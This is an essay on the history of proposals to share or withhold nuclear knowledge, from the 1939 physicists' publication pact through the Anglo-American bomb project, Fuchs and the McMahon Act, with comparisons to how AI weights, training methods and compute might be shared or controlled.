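# Sharing or Withholding Dangerous Technical Knowledge: Proposals for International Control from the Atomic Bomb to AI

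## What is shared, with whom and when

A country that develops a dangerous technology first can keep the knowledge secret, share it with allies, offer it to rivals in return for controls, or hand it to an international body. Scientists and governments argued over these options for the atomic bomb from the months after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 to the American plans of 1946 for "international control". At the time, that phrase meant placing nuclear technology under an agreement or body with power over states. Scientists and governments are now arguing over the same options again for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

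In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson (1945), raised with Harry Truman the question of whether to share the atomic bomb with other nations. They met on 25 April, less than two weeks into Truman's presidency and more than three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson expected a working bomb within four months and thought that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but he was practically certain that the lead would not last. Scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process, though few knew all of it, and cheaper methods would probably bring the weapon within reach of smaller nations or even groups. He therefore considered whether to share it and, "if so shared, upon what terms", to be "a primary question of our foreign relations".

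Any answer has to settle four things: what to share, with whom, when, and in return for what.

A country can share basic science, know-how, materials, finished systems or safety methods. Basic science means the general principles of a technology, which competent researchers elsewhere can discover for themselves. Know-how means the practical methods, designs and manufacturing experience that turn the science into a working system. Materials include uranium, finished systems include reactors, and safety methods make an accident or unauthorised use less likely. The giver keeps more control over some of these than over others. Once an equation is published, everyone has access to it and nobody can take it back. An engineer on loan to an ally shares know-how with that ally alone, at least for a while. A country that owns uranium can count it, guard it and stop further shipments.

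The recipients may be allies, rivals, an international body or the public, but it is not always clear which label applies. In 1945 the Soviet Union was a wartime ally of the United States and a likely rival after the war. Truman told reporters on 8 October 1945 that the United States would not share its engineering secrets with its allies (Truman Library, 1945). When a reporter asked whether Britain was not already in on them, Truman replied that Britain and Canada were, because they were partners, but added that the Americans had all the practical information.

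Timing matters because a technological lead shrinks over time. A government can offer to share a technology before using it, after first using it but while it still has a monopoly, or once others have caught up. It can also release everything at once or in stages, as each part of an agreement takes effect. Time's *Heads Up*, from October 1945, estimated that the American advantage would probably last two or three years and said that American bargaining power fell with every month without a binding agreement.

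In return for technical knowledge, a government may ask for nothing, or for money, raw materials, a political concession, a promise not to build the weapon, or the right to check that the other side is keeping its promise. Stimson thought that controlling the bomb would require "thorough-going rights of inspection" beyond anything states had yet contemplated.

### Fissile material and the Manhattan Project

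A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in the core of atoms, strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Materials that can sustain this chain reaction are called fissile, and the two most important for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium. An explosion requires a minimum quantity of fissile material, called the critical mass, so a state cannot make a bomb from an excellent design alone. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) still describes obtaining this material as a necessary and technically challenging step for any state or terrorist group that wants a weapon.

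Leslie Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, explained why uranium-235 was so hard to obtain. It makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions, so no chemical process will separate the two. Engineers instead had to use the slight physical difference between them, for example by pumping a uranium gas through a long series of porous membranes, each of which slightly raised the share of uranium-235.

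Plutonium poses a different problem because almost none occurs in nature. Nuclear reactors produce it when uranium-235 splits and releases neutrons, which turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them. But someone has to build a reactor, run it for months and handle the radioactive used fuel.

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with Britain as a junior partner. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of construction in 1942, and General Groves directed the work. Nobody knew whether the uranium or plutonium route would succeed, and according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* the government pursued both. It built three main sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee to enrich uranium, Hanford in Washington State to produce plutonium,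 and Los Alamos in New Mexico to design and build the bombs. Production was slow and difficult, and the plants did not make enough material for the first weapons until mid-1945.

The Manhattan Project spent far more on Oak Ridge and Hanford than on Los Alamos. It had cost about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, $390 million for Hanford and $74 million for Los Alamos. In April 1945, by Groves's count, about 79,000 people were building or operating the Oak Ridge plants. Los Alamos employed about 6,100, and Hanford, where construction was essentially finished, needed some 6,500 to run it.

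The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates from these figures that some 80 percent of the money went on the plants for fissile material and 4 percent on Los Alamos. He suggests that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He explains the German failure in the same way. In his account, German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to turning it into an industrial programme. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

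Spending is only a rough guide to difficulty. Los Alamos cost little compared with the production plants, but its scientists found in 1944 that their simpler bomb design would not work with plutonium. They were unsure enough of the replacement to test it in New Mexico in July 1945 before its use in war. A country trying to repeat the work would need the plants most of all, but it would also have to get the design right.

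### The "atomic secret"

Much of the American public spoke of "the secret" of the bomb as if it were a single thing, like a formula in a safe, which the government could lock away or give to the Russians. Time described the popular question as whether to "share the secret of the bomb with the Russians" or keep it.

Scientists who had worked on the bomb answered that there was no such secret. The physics came largely from papers that researchers in several countries had published before the war. Truman accepted this in a message to Congress on 3 October 1945 (Truman Library, 1945). He said scientists were practically unanimous that the essential theory was already widely known, and he added that foreign research could catch up with the rest in time.

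Late in 1945, the chemist Thorfin Hogness, who had directed a division of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, argued in the University of Chicago Magazine that the most valuable piece of information was that a bomb would work at all, and that Hiroshima had revealed it to every power. He thought Germany might have tried a hundred times harder had its leaders trusted their scientists and feared that an enemy would get the bomb first. What remained secret after Hiroshima was mostly know-how, which took industry to apply. Hogness found it conceivable that giving another country all the basic science would not bring its first bomb forward by one day, because it would still lack the factories and technical skill.

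Truman made nearly the same distinction. He told reporters on 8 October that the American secret was the practical know-how, which he compared to knowing how to build a B-29 bomber or mass-produce cars. He said that even the know-how would be of little use to other countries without the industrial plant to apply it.

Hogness and his colleagues were fighting a bill in Congress that would have given a government commission wide powers over nuclear research, and their claim that secrecy was futile helped that campaign. Hogness conceded that it might be wise to withhold some purely military details, such as the detonating mechanism. But an independent experiment soon gave some support to the claim about secrecy.

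*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the atomic bomb, tried in the autumn of 1945 to see how much they could work out about it. They used pre-war papers and the Smyth report, a technical history of the project that the government had issued three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Among other things, they worked out the principle of implosion, which the Nagasaki bomb relied on and the government kept classified until 1951. An official accused them of having seen secret reports. They replied that they had not, and that the word "implosion" was in the dictionary. Under pressure from Groves, they agreed to leave the section on bomb design out of their book.

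The episode makes it harder to separate basic science from know-how, since capable outsiders had reached an idea that the authorities counted as a weapon secret. It is weaker evidence about whether they could have built anything. The Smyth report barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium, and official accounts left out most of the metallurgy and the engineering of the large plants. Officials could release the physics because it was the least secret part. In his 2013 article, Wellerstein suggests that this selective openness contributed to the public's mistaken view of the bomb as a feat of physics.

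People also held this belief despite evidence they themselves accepted. In a national survey from the summer of 1946, only 2% said that other countries could never make the bomb, and another 5% thought it would take them ten years or "a long time" (Eberhart, 1947). Yet those who knew of the United Nations were overwhelmingly against letting it control the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean giving the secret away to foreigners. Most of these opponents had just said that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon.

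The Atomic Scientists of Chicago predicted that the American monopoly on the bomb would last two to five years. Groves usually said twenty, partly because he believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's supply of nuclear fuel, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. When Truman announced the news that September, he recalled saying in 1945 that the theory was widely known (Truman Library, 1949). The date fits the scientists' forecast, but it is not a clean test of their reasoning, because Soviet spies had taken know-how out of the Manhattan Project and nobody can say exactly how long the work would have taken without it.

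### The AI counterparts

AI developers also hold several things that they could share or withhold separately. Researchers publish general ideas in papers. Training methods are the practical knowledge of how to choose and prepare the data, what to adjust and in what order, and how to keep a very large training run from failing. The run produces weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. A company that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model. Customers send requests to the company's machines and receive answers, and the company can cut them off. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them.

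Compute is what writers on AI policy most often compare to fissile material, because it is a physical input with few suppliers. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found several proposals to control the supply of advanced chips the way fissile material is controlled. The other comparisons in the table are looser.

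| What a developer could share | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Basic science | Authors can release working code with a paper, so the step from idea to system is often far shorter than it was for fission. |
| Training methods | Know-how | Private companies hold much of it and their staff carry it from one employer to the next, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear work. |
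| Weights | A finished weapon | Anyone with the file can copy it for almost nothing, while every bomb needs its own fissile material. |
| Access through a company's service | Electricity from a reactor that someone else runs | A customer can use a model's answers to train another model, but electricity teaches its buyer nothing about the reactor. |
| Compute | Fissile material and the plants that make it | Chips serve a great many ordinary businesses, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the nuclear supply chain was easier to control without disrupting industry. |

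Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that a state can detect a rival's nuclear tests and missile deployments without the rival's help, but would find AI development harder to follow from outside. A country that asks for a promise about AI in return may therefore need more intrusive checks than it would for a promise not to test a bomb.

Safety methods have no row of their own because they can belong to any of these categories, from a published principle to a piece of equipment, which makes them harder to share than they may seem. Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that a general explanation was not enough to share the more complex safety technologies. The two sides had to work closely on technical details and trust each other a good deal, because each risked exposing sensitive information about its own systems.

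## The physicists' attempt to stop publishing on fission, 1939–1940

The first dispute over withholding nuclear knowledge concerned basic science and arose among physicists before governments showed much interest. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone had discovered fission, and saw that it might drive a bomb. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patent, and found the idea of secrecy in science alien.

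The discovery of fission made a chain reaction much more plausible. In January 1939 Szilard, then unemployed in New York, asked for secrecy from Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard later recalled, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), written partly with AI in mind, finds the same confusion among AI researchers. People who build AI systems call it conservative to assume that progress will be no faster than expected, while safety researchers call it conservative to assume it will be faster.

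### The pact of spring 1939

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few that could test whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard explained that such neutrons could make bombs possible, said that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back publication, and promised a cable if they decided anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

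The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view, and he asked the journal to wait. Ord sees deferring to the majority in this way as a way around the "unilateralist's curse," which arises when several people can each release something alone, so that the one most optimistic about the consequences decides for everybody. The decision at Columbia did not bind the physicists in Paris.

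When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was nothing left to protect. Szilard replied that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of those neutrons causes another fission. The rest can escape or be absorbed by other atoms. With two neutrons per fission, half must cause another fission, but with three and a half, fewer than three in ten must. The Columbia group estimated about two and thought a chain reaction only barely possible. Szilard also believed that silence would give the Americans leverage, because they could read Joliot-Curie's results but he could not read theirs.

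On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a full plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first. The journals would delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* also joined. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

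Joliot-Curie cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and soon afterwards that he would publish. According to Weart, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues disliked secrecy on principle and expected nuclear power sooner than nuclear weapons. They needed money to develop nuclear power, which would be harder to raise if others published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two Central European refugees were promoting. An American news service had meanwhile reported, wrongly, that the Washington group had discovered fission neutrons before them, so the secret already seemed to be getting out.

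In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie told Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that a pact would work only if it covered every laboratory that could take up the question. Eugene Wigner, a third Hungarian in Szilard's circle, similarly warned a British colleague that American physicists stood to lose if others published while they waited. If one laboratory published, it would reveal the result to everyone and take the credit from those who had kept quiet, so each had reason to publish as soon as it expected another to do so. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem, but only Columbia was running a similar experiment.

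Columbia then released its papers, and on 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. It persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Ord writes that by the end of April Germany had held a secret meeting on fission and its War Office had begun a secret project.

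Even a successful pact might have delayed the spread of this knowledge by only months. After the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, and other laboratories would eventually have measured how many neutrons fission releases. Szilard did not treat the defeat as final. In July he wrote to Joliot-Curie that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might later establish "a sort of second line of defense".

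### Censorship by mail

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists kept publishing. In April 1940, Szilard raised secrecy with the US government's committee on uranium, which he and Albert Einstein had helped to bring about. An admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

In February Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print them. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Because young physicists had more to lose by not publishing than famous ones, he suggested a fund to compensate those who withheld their work. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that reactors would make plutonium, which nobody had yet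 isolated, and that plutonium would undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He delayed publication at Szilard's request.

Then, on 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, but had not recognised its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Earlier that month, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had made the case for censorship to the National Research Council, an American scientific body, which appointed him chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. On his own initiative, he then wrote to journal editors proposing a voluntary plan, and the outcry over the neptunium letter helped win acceptance for it.

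Journal editors sent Breit the fission papers they received. His committee circulated them by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. He promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The *Physical Review* published its withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

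Breit offered authors much the same bargain as Weisskopf had, but France was now collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also had an official position and needed only American editors to agree. Szilard's failed campaign may still have helped Breit. In a 2015 study of Szilard, which Hatz summarises, Katja Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous at best, but thought his efforts probably contributed to the later censorship.

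### Graphite and the German reactor

If withholding affected the war, it most likely did so through graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a convenient candidate. Heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen, is a better moderator but was very scarce.

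In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a passing neutron. Their figure, 3.0 millibarns, was low enough for carbon to be used in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, then took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the result secret.

Nine months later Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a neutron absorption of 9.2 millibarns in the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. They subtracted the effect of the impurities they could find and estimated that pure carbon would absorb 7.5, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project came to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart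 thought publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord believes withholding it probably forced Germany to depend on heavy water.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. Using modern data, they calculate a neutron absorption cross-section of about 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon and about 7.7 for Bothe's graphite, which was higher mainly because it contained boron. Bothe was therefore right about the graphite he could get, though wrong about carbon itself. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. In its review of February 1942, the army acknowledged the boron but considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, had ended in January 1940,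 and coke of any kind was extremely scarce.

Events in the United States support their argument. Fermi's 3.0 was close to the modern value largely by luck, since he had measured impure commercial graphite and errors in his method made the graphite look better than it was. The Americans also needed more than this number to build a reactor. They succeeded only in December 1942, after physicists had found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and the government had given graphite the highest wartime priority. The manufacturer ran its furnaces hotter and for longer, and washed its workers' clothes in boron-free soap. The withheld figure was basic science, and Germany also lacked the raw material and know-how to use it.

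The secrecy probably mattered less than Weart supposed. If Bothe had read the American figure for graphite in 1940, he would have had good reason to suspect his sample while the German army was still interested in the project. But Soviet physicists published an accurate figure in the *Physical Review* that same year, and, as Ord points out, the Germans appear not to have noticed. The secrecy also left British physicists unaware that they too had wrongly rejected graphite, until the Americans told them.

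### What the silence gave away

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. The bookseller Ptak says their paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals for responses and found none. He noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

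Ord tells a similar story without naming Flerov and dates it to 1940. The later date is more plausible, since American censorship began only in the middle of that year and a gap in the journals takes time to notice. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving this signal. It is hard to judge how much the signal contributed, because Soviet spies had already sent Moscow a summary of British bomb research in September 1941.

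Szilard had also treated secrecy as evidence when he drafted a new appeal to Joliot-Curie in April 1940, citing reports that Germany was preventing publication on uranium and working on it in secret. But silence can show only that somebody takes a subject seriously. Flerov could not learn from it that a reactor would run on natural uranium or that the reactor would make plutonium. According to Ord, the Soviets learned both through espionage in March 1943.

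### How fast the ideas spread

Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany in a war he expected soon, so a delay of a few years might have been enough. Turner's plutonium idea is a good test of how much withholding research delayed other countries, because Ord dates when each country had it. The Americans had it in May 1940, the Germans by July 1940 and the British in early 1941. Withholding Turner's paper delayed Germany, the country Szilard most feared, by two months at most. The Soviet Union took almost three years, though the German invasion had also disrupted its research. After learning about plutonium from spies, Soviet physicists went back to the Berkeley paper on neptunium, which had been available for three years, and found it useful.

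Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. He uses this estimate to argue against a proposal that developers should first make AI more powerful and turn to safety and control just before it reaches strong general intelligence. He argues that even a developer with security as tight as that of Los Alamos would have rivals just behind it and almost no time to spend on safety, so research on control, safety and ethics has to proceed alongside AI development.

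The estimate is loose for such a firm conclusion, since two months would leave little time for safety research but two years could leave a good deal. It also measures how fast ideas spread, and a rival that has the idea may still lack the means to use it. The Soviet Union knew a great deal about the American bomb by 1945 but needed four more years to test its own. Ord concedes that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and he says he is guessing that spying will remain as effective. His advice is sounder, because a developer that cannot tell how long its lead will last has good reason not to leave safety until the end.

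## How the United States and Britain shared the bomb project and then stopped

In the summer of 1940, while Gregory Breit's committee was taking control of American papers on fission, the British government decided to give the United States its most valuable military technology. France had just fallen, German aircraft were attacking Britain, and British industry could not make enough of what British scientists had invented. The United States had far more factories but was still neutral.

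### The Tizard Mission

Winston Churchill, the new prime minister, at first wanted "something very definite in return" for British secrets and preferred to wait until the Americans were closer to war (Lee, *Crucial?*, 2022). He then changed his mind and sent Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser on air defence, to Washington with permission to describe everything Britain was doing in science. A small party of scientists and officers sailed on 29 August (WETA, *The Tizard Mission*, 2015).

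They brought a black tin trunk containing a cavity magnetron, a device that generated short radio waves powerful enough for radar sets that fitted inside an aircraft. *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* (Brittain, 1985) credits the device with profoundly influencing the outcome of the war. The mission also disclosed the Merlin aircraft engine and the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell as it nears its target. Only three of the official meetings dealt with nuclear weapons. The physicist John Cockcroft used them to tell the Americans what a British committee had learned about the bomb.

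Tizard asked for no particular secret in exchange, and Lee calls the mission a rare case of unconditional sharing. Britain still expected to benefit, because it needed American laboratories and factories to develop and mass-produce its inventions. American officials had less reason to share. According to a government history published through GovInfo, they worried after the fall of France that Germany might quickly defeat Britain and that American secrets would be compromised.

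### Britain's lead in 1941

Britain was also ahead on the theory of the bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about one kilogram of uranium-235 could be enough for an explosion, when earlier estimates had run to tons. Their figure was too low. By the end of 1942 American planners expected an efficient bomb to need 25 kilograms, but a large industrial plant could produce even that much. The British committee, code-named MAUD, concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible but very expensive.

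The Americans hardly reacted to its reports. Mark Oliphant, a committee member, flew to the United States that August to discuss radar. He found the chairman of the American uranium committee so secretive that Oliphant briefed the other members himself. He then briefed Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, telling Oppenheimer that he had no official authority to do so. Leo Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

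In October Franklin Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool, noncommittal reply, which Lee counts among his more serious errors in dealing with the Americans. By June 1942, when Churchill asked Roosevelt to pool everything on equal terms, the American project had overtaken the British one. Churchill left believing that Roosevelt had agreed, but nobody wrote the agreement down. The International Churchill Society (2013) notes that the Americans running the project could therefore be unaware of it, or pretend to be. John Anderson, the British minister in charge, warned that summer that Britain's knowledge was quickly losing its bargaining value.

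### The American restriction of 1943

In late 1942 the American project moved from research to building plants. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, reconsidered the exchange of information with Britain in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942, National Security Archive). He assumed that the only reason for allies to exchange military secrets was to help win their shared war. Britain had said that it would not build production plants during the war, so American plant designs could not help Britain against Germany.

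Bush considered ending all exchange, sharing everything, or giving each side only what it could use immediately. He thought ending exchange would slow the American project only slightly and make secrecy easier, but that Britain would object strongly and Canada might withhold heavy water or uranium ore. He therefore recommended sharing only what was immediately useful. Firms in both countries could freely exchange information about separating uranium by pumping it through membranes, since both were working on that. They could exchange plutonium research but not plant designs, and they could exchange nothing about bomb design. Roosevelt approved the plan, and it took effect in early 1943.

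According to Wellerstein's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), Bush and his deputy, James Conant, also suspected that Britain was more interested in its scientific and commercial position after the war than in the bomb itself. Wallace Akers, who directed the British project, came from Imperial Chemical Industries, which might profit from nuclear power. British ministers did worry about being left without know-how after the war. But the Americans had similar ambitions. Bush argued in his own report that if nations were going to build nuclear power plants, the United States had to be one of them. *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War* (Turchetti, 2020) adds that American firms such as DuPont hoped to profit.

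Churchill complained in a telegram of 16 February, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), that the War Department wanted to know about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". He kept pressing Roosevelt's staff through the spring, and Akers later gave up his part in the negotiations.

### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt restored the exchange at a conference in Quebec. In Lee's account, Churchill agreed in return that an American would command the Normandy landings. The two leaders signed the agreement on 19 August 1943, and its text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has five clauses:

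1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give information about the project to third parties without the other's consent.
4. Britain gave up any claim to industrial or commercial benefits after the war, except those that the American president considered fair.
5. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. Its members and their immediate advisers could exchange information on everything. Scientists in the two countries could exchange research if they worked on the same part of the project. The committee would approve any exchange about the design, construction or operation of large plants case by case, and only if it would help finish the bomb sooner.

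The second clause gave Britain a say in whether the United States used the bomb, and Britain formally consented to its use against Japan in July 1945. The fourth clause addressed American suspicion about Britain's commercial motives, because in it Britain gave up the industrial advantage it was suspected of seeking.

The fifth clause opened research to the British but left most know-how under American control. Robert Norris, a biographer of General Groves, pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the wording let Groves withhold information about the plants. British scientists saw almost nothing of the plutonium works at Hanford, which their leader, James Chadwick, visited once. But the agreement also let them into Los Alamos, though Bush had meant to tell them nothing about its work. They learned bomb design there, as well as a good deal about plutonium.

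Britain sent about thirty scientists to Los Alamos, and several of them led research groups. Frisch ran an experiment that helped determine how much enriched uranium the Hiroshima bomb needed. An official American history later called the British contribution "in no sense vital". Lee thinks the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb without British help, but might not have had a weapon ready by August 1945.

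The ban on telling third parties soon caused trouble because Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed in September 1942 to give each other information on weapons when asked, or explain why they refused. British officials realised that if Moscow asked about atomic energy, an honest explanation for refusing would reveal the secret deal with the Americans. According to Turchetti, they proposed a three-way treaty that would let each country refuse without giving a reason. American military chiefs thought it unnecessary and turned it down in early 1944.

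### Klaus Fuchs

A member of the British mission was by then passing information to Moscow. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1941 while working with Peierls. He went to the United States with the mission at the end of 1943 and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

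Conant had argued in 1942 that excluding the British would make secrecy easier. Wellerstein, who calls Fuchs the most significant of the wartime atomic spies, thinks the Fuchs case proved Conant right, but he also notes that Fuchs and his British colleagues made major contributions to the bomb. Excluding them would not have stopped the spying, because Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave Moscow information on the same design.

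Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. David Holloway, who wrote a leading history of the Soviet project, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. These estimates cover all the spies together, so they don't show how much time Fuchs saved.

The design he supplied mattered. Soviet leaders chose to copy the American plutonium bomb for their first test in August 1949 because they knew it worked, although their own physicists were developing a lighter and more powerful one. But the test also had to wait for plutonium, because uranium was scarce and the first Soviet production reactor started only in June 1948.

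### The McMahon Act

Britain expected the exchange to continue after the war. Roosevelt had promised this in a private note that he and Churchill agreed on at Hyde Park in 1944. In November 1945, Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". The British then asked for help with a plutonium reactor of their own.

*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson's memorandum for the State Department, describes the quarrel that followed. Truman said the promise covered only basic science, not plant designs. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, replied that Britain had given up its wartime work at home and deserved help in resuming it. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium ore, where they benefited most. American officials were also reluctant to help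 build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and they feared that a new deal with Britain would damage the United Nations talks on international control. Negotiations stalled in the spring of 1946, months before Congress acted.

Congress was meanwhile working on a bill by Senator Brien McMahon. Scientists preferred it to the bill that Thorfin Hogness and his colleagues had opposed, because it put civilians in charge and was more favorable to open research. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with documents that exposed a spy ring in Canada. The case became public in February 1946, while a Senate committee was revising the bill. In March the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Anglo-Canadian project and had given Soviet intelligence samples of uranium. The committee replaced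 a section on the "dissemination" of information with a much stricter one on its "control".

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), which Truman signed on 1 August, made it illegal to export fissile material or help produce it abroad. It also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power, except what officials had specifically released. The law made no exception for allies. It provided for sharing information about industrial uses with other countries, but only after Congress declared that effective safeguards against military use existed.

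The spy case helped make the Act stricter, but American reluctance to share plant designs dated back to the restriction of 1943. Lee reports a recent argument that the Act mainly gave legal force to existing American policy. However, the Act removed the room for negotiation that the policy had left. British scientists still at Los Alamos lost access to reports they had been using freely. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, and when Churchill showed it to McMahon years later, the senator said there would have been no such Act if Congress had known.

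### The British bomb

Shortly before the Act passed, Attlee told the American ambassador that Britain would seek to build its own plants if it became law. In October 1946 his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb "with the bloody Union Jack on top of it". He did not want an American secretary of state to talk to a British minister again the way one had just talked to him. In January 1947 a small group of ministers formally decided to build the bomb.

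William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design of the British bomb. He and his colleagues remembered a great deal, but the Manhattan Project had divided work so strictly that no group had seen everything. They had to work out some of the missing information, make components to unusually fine tolerances and, hardest of all, produce plutonium. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

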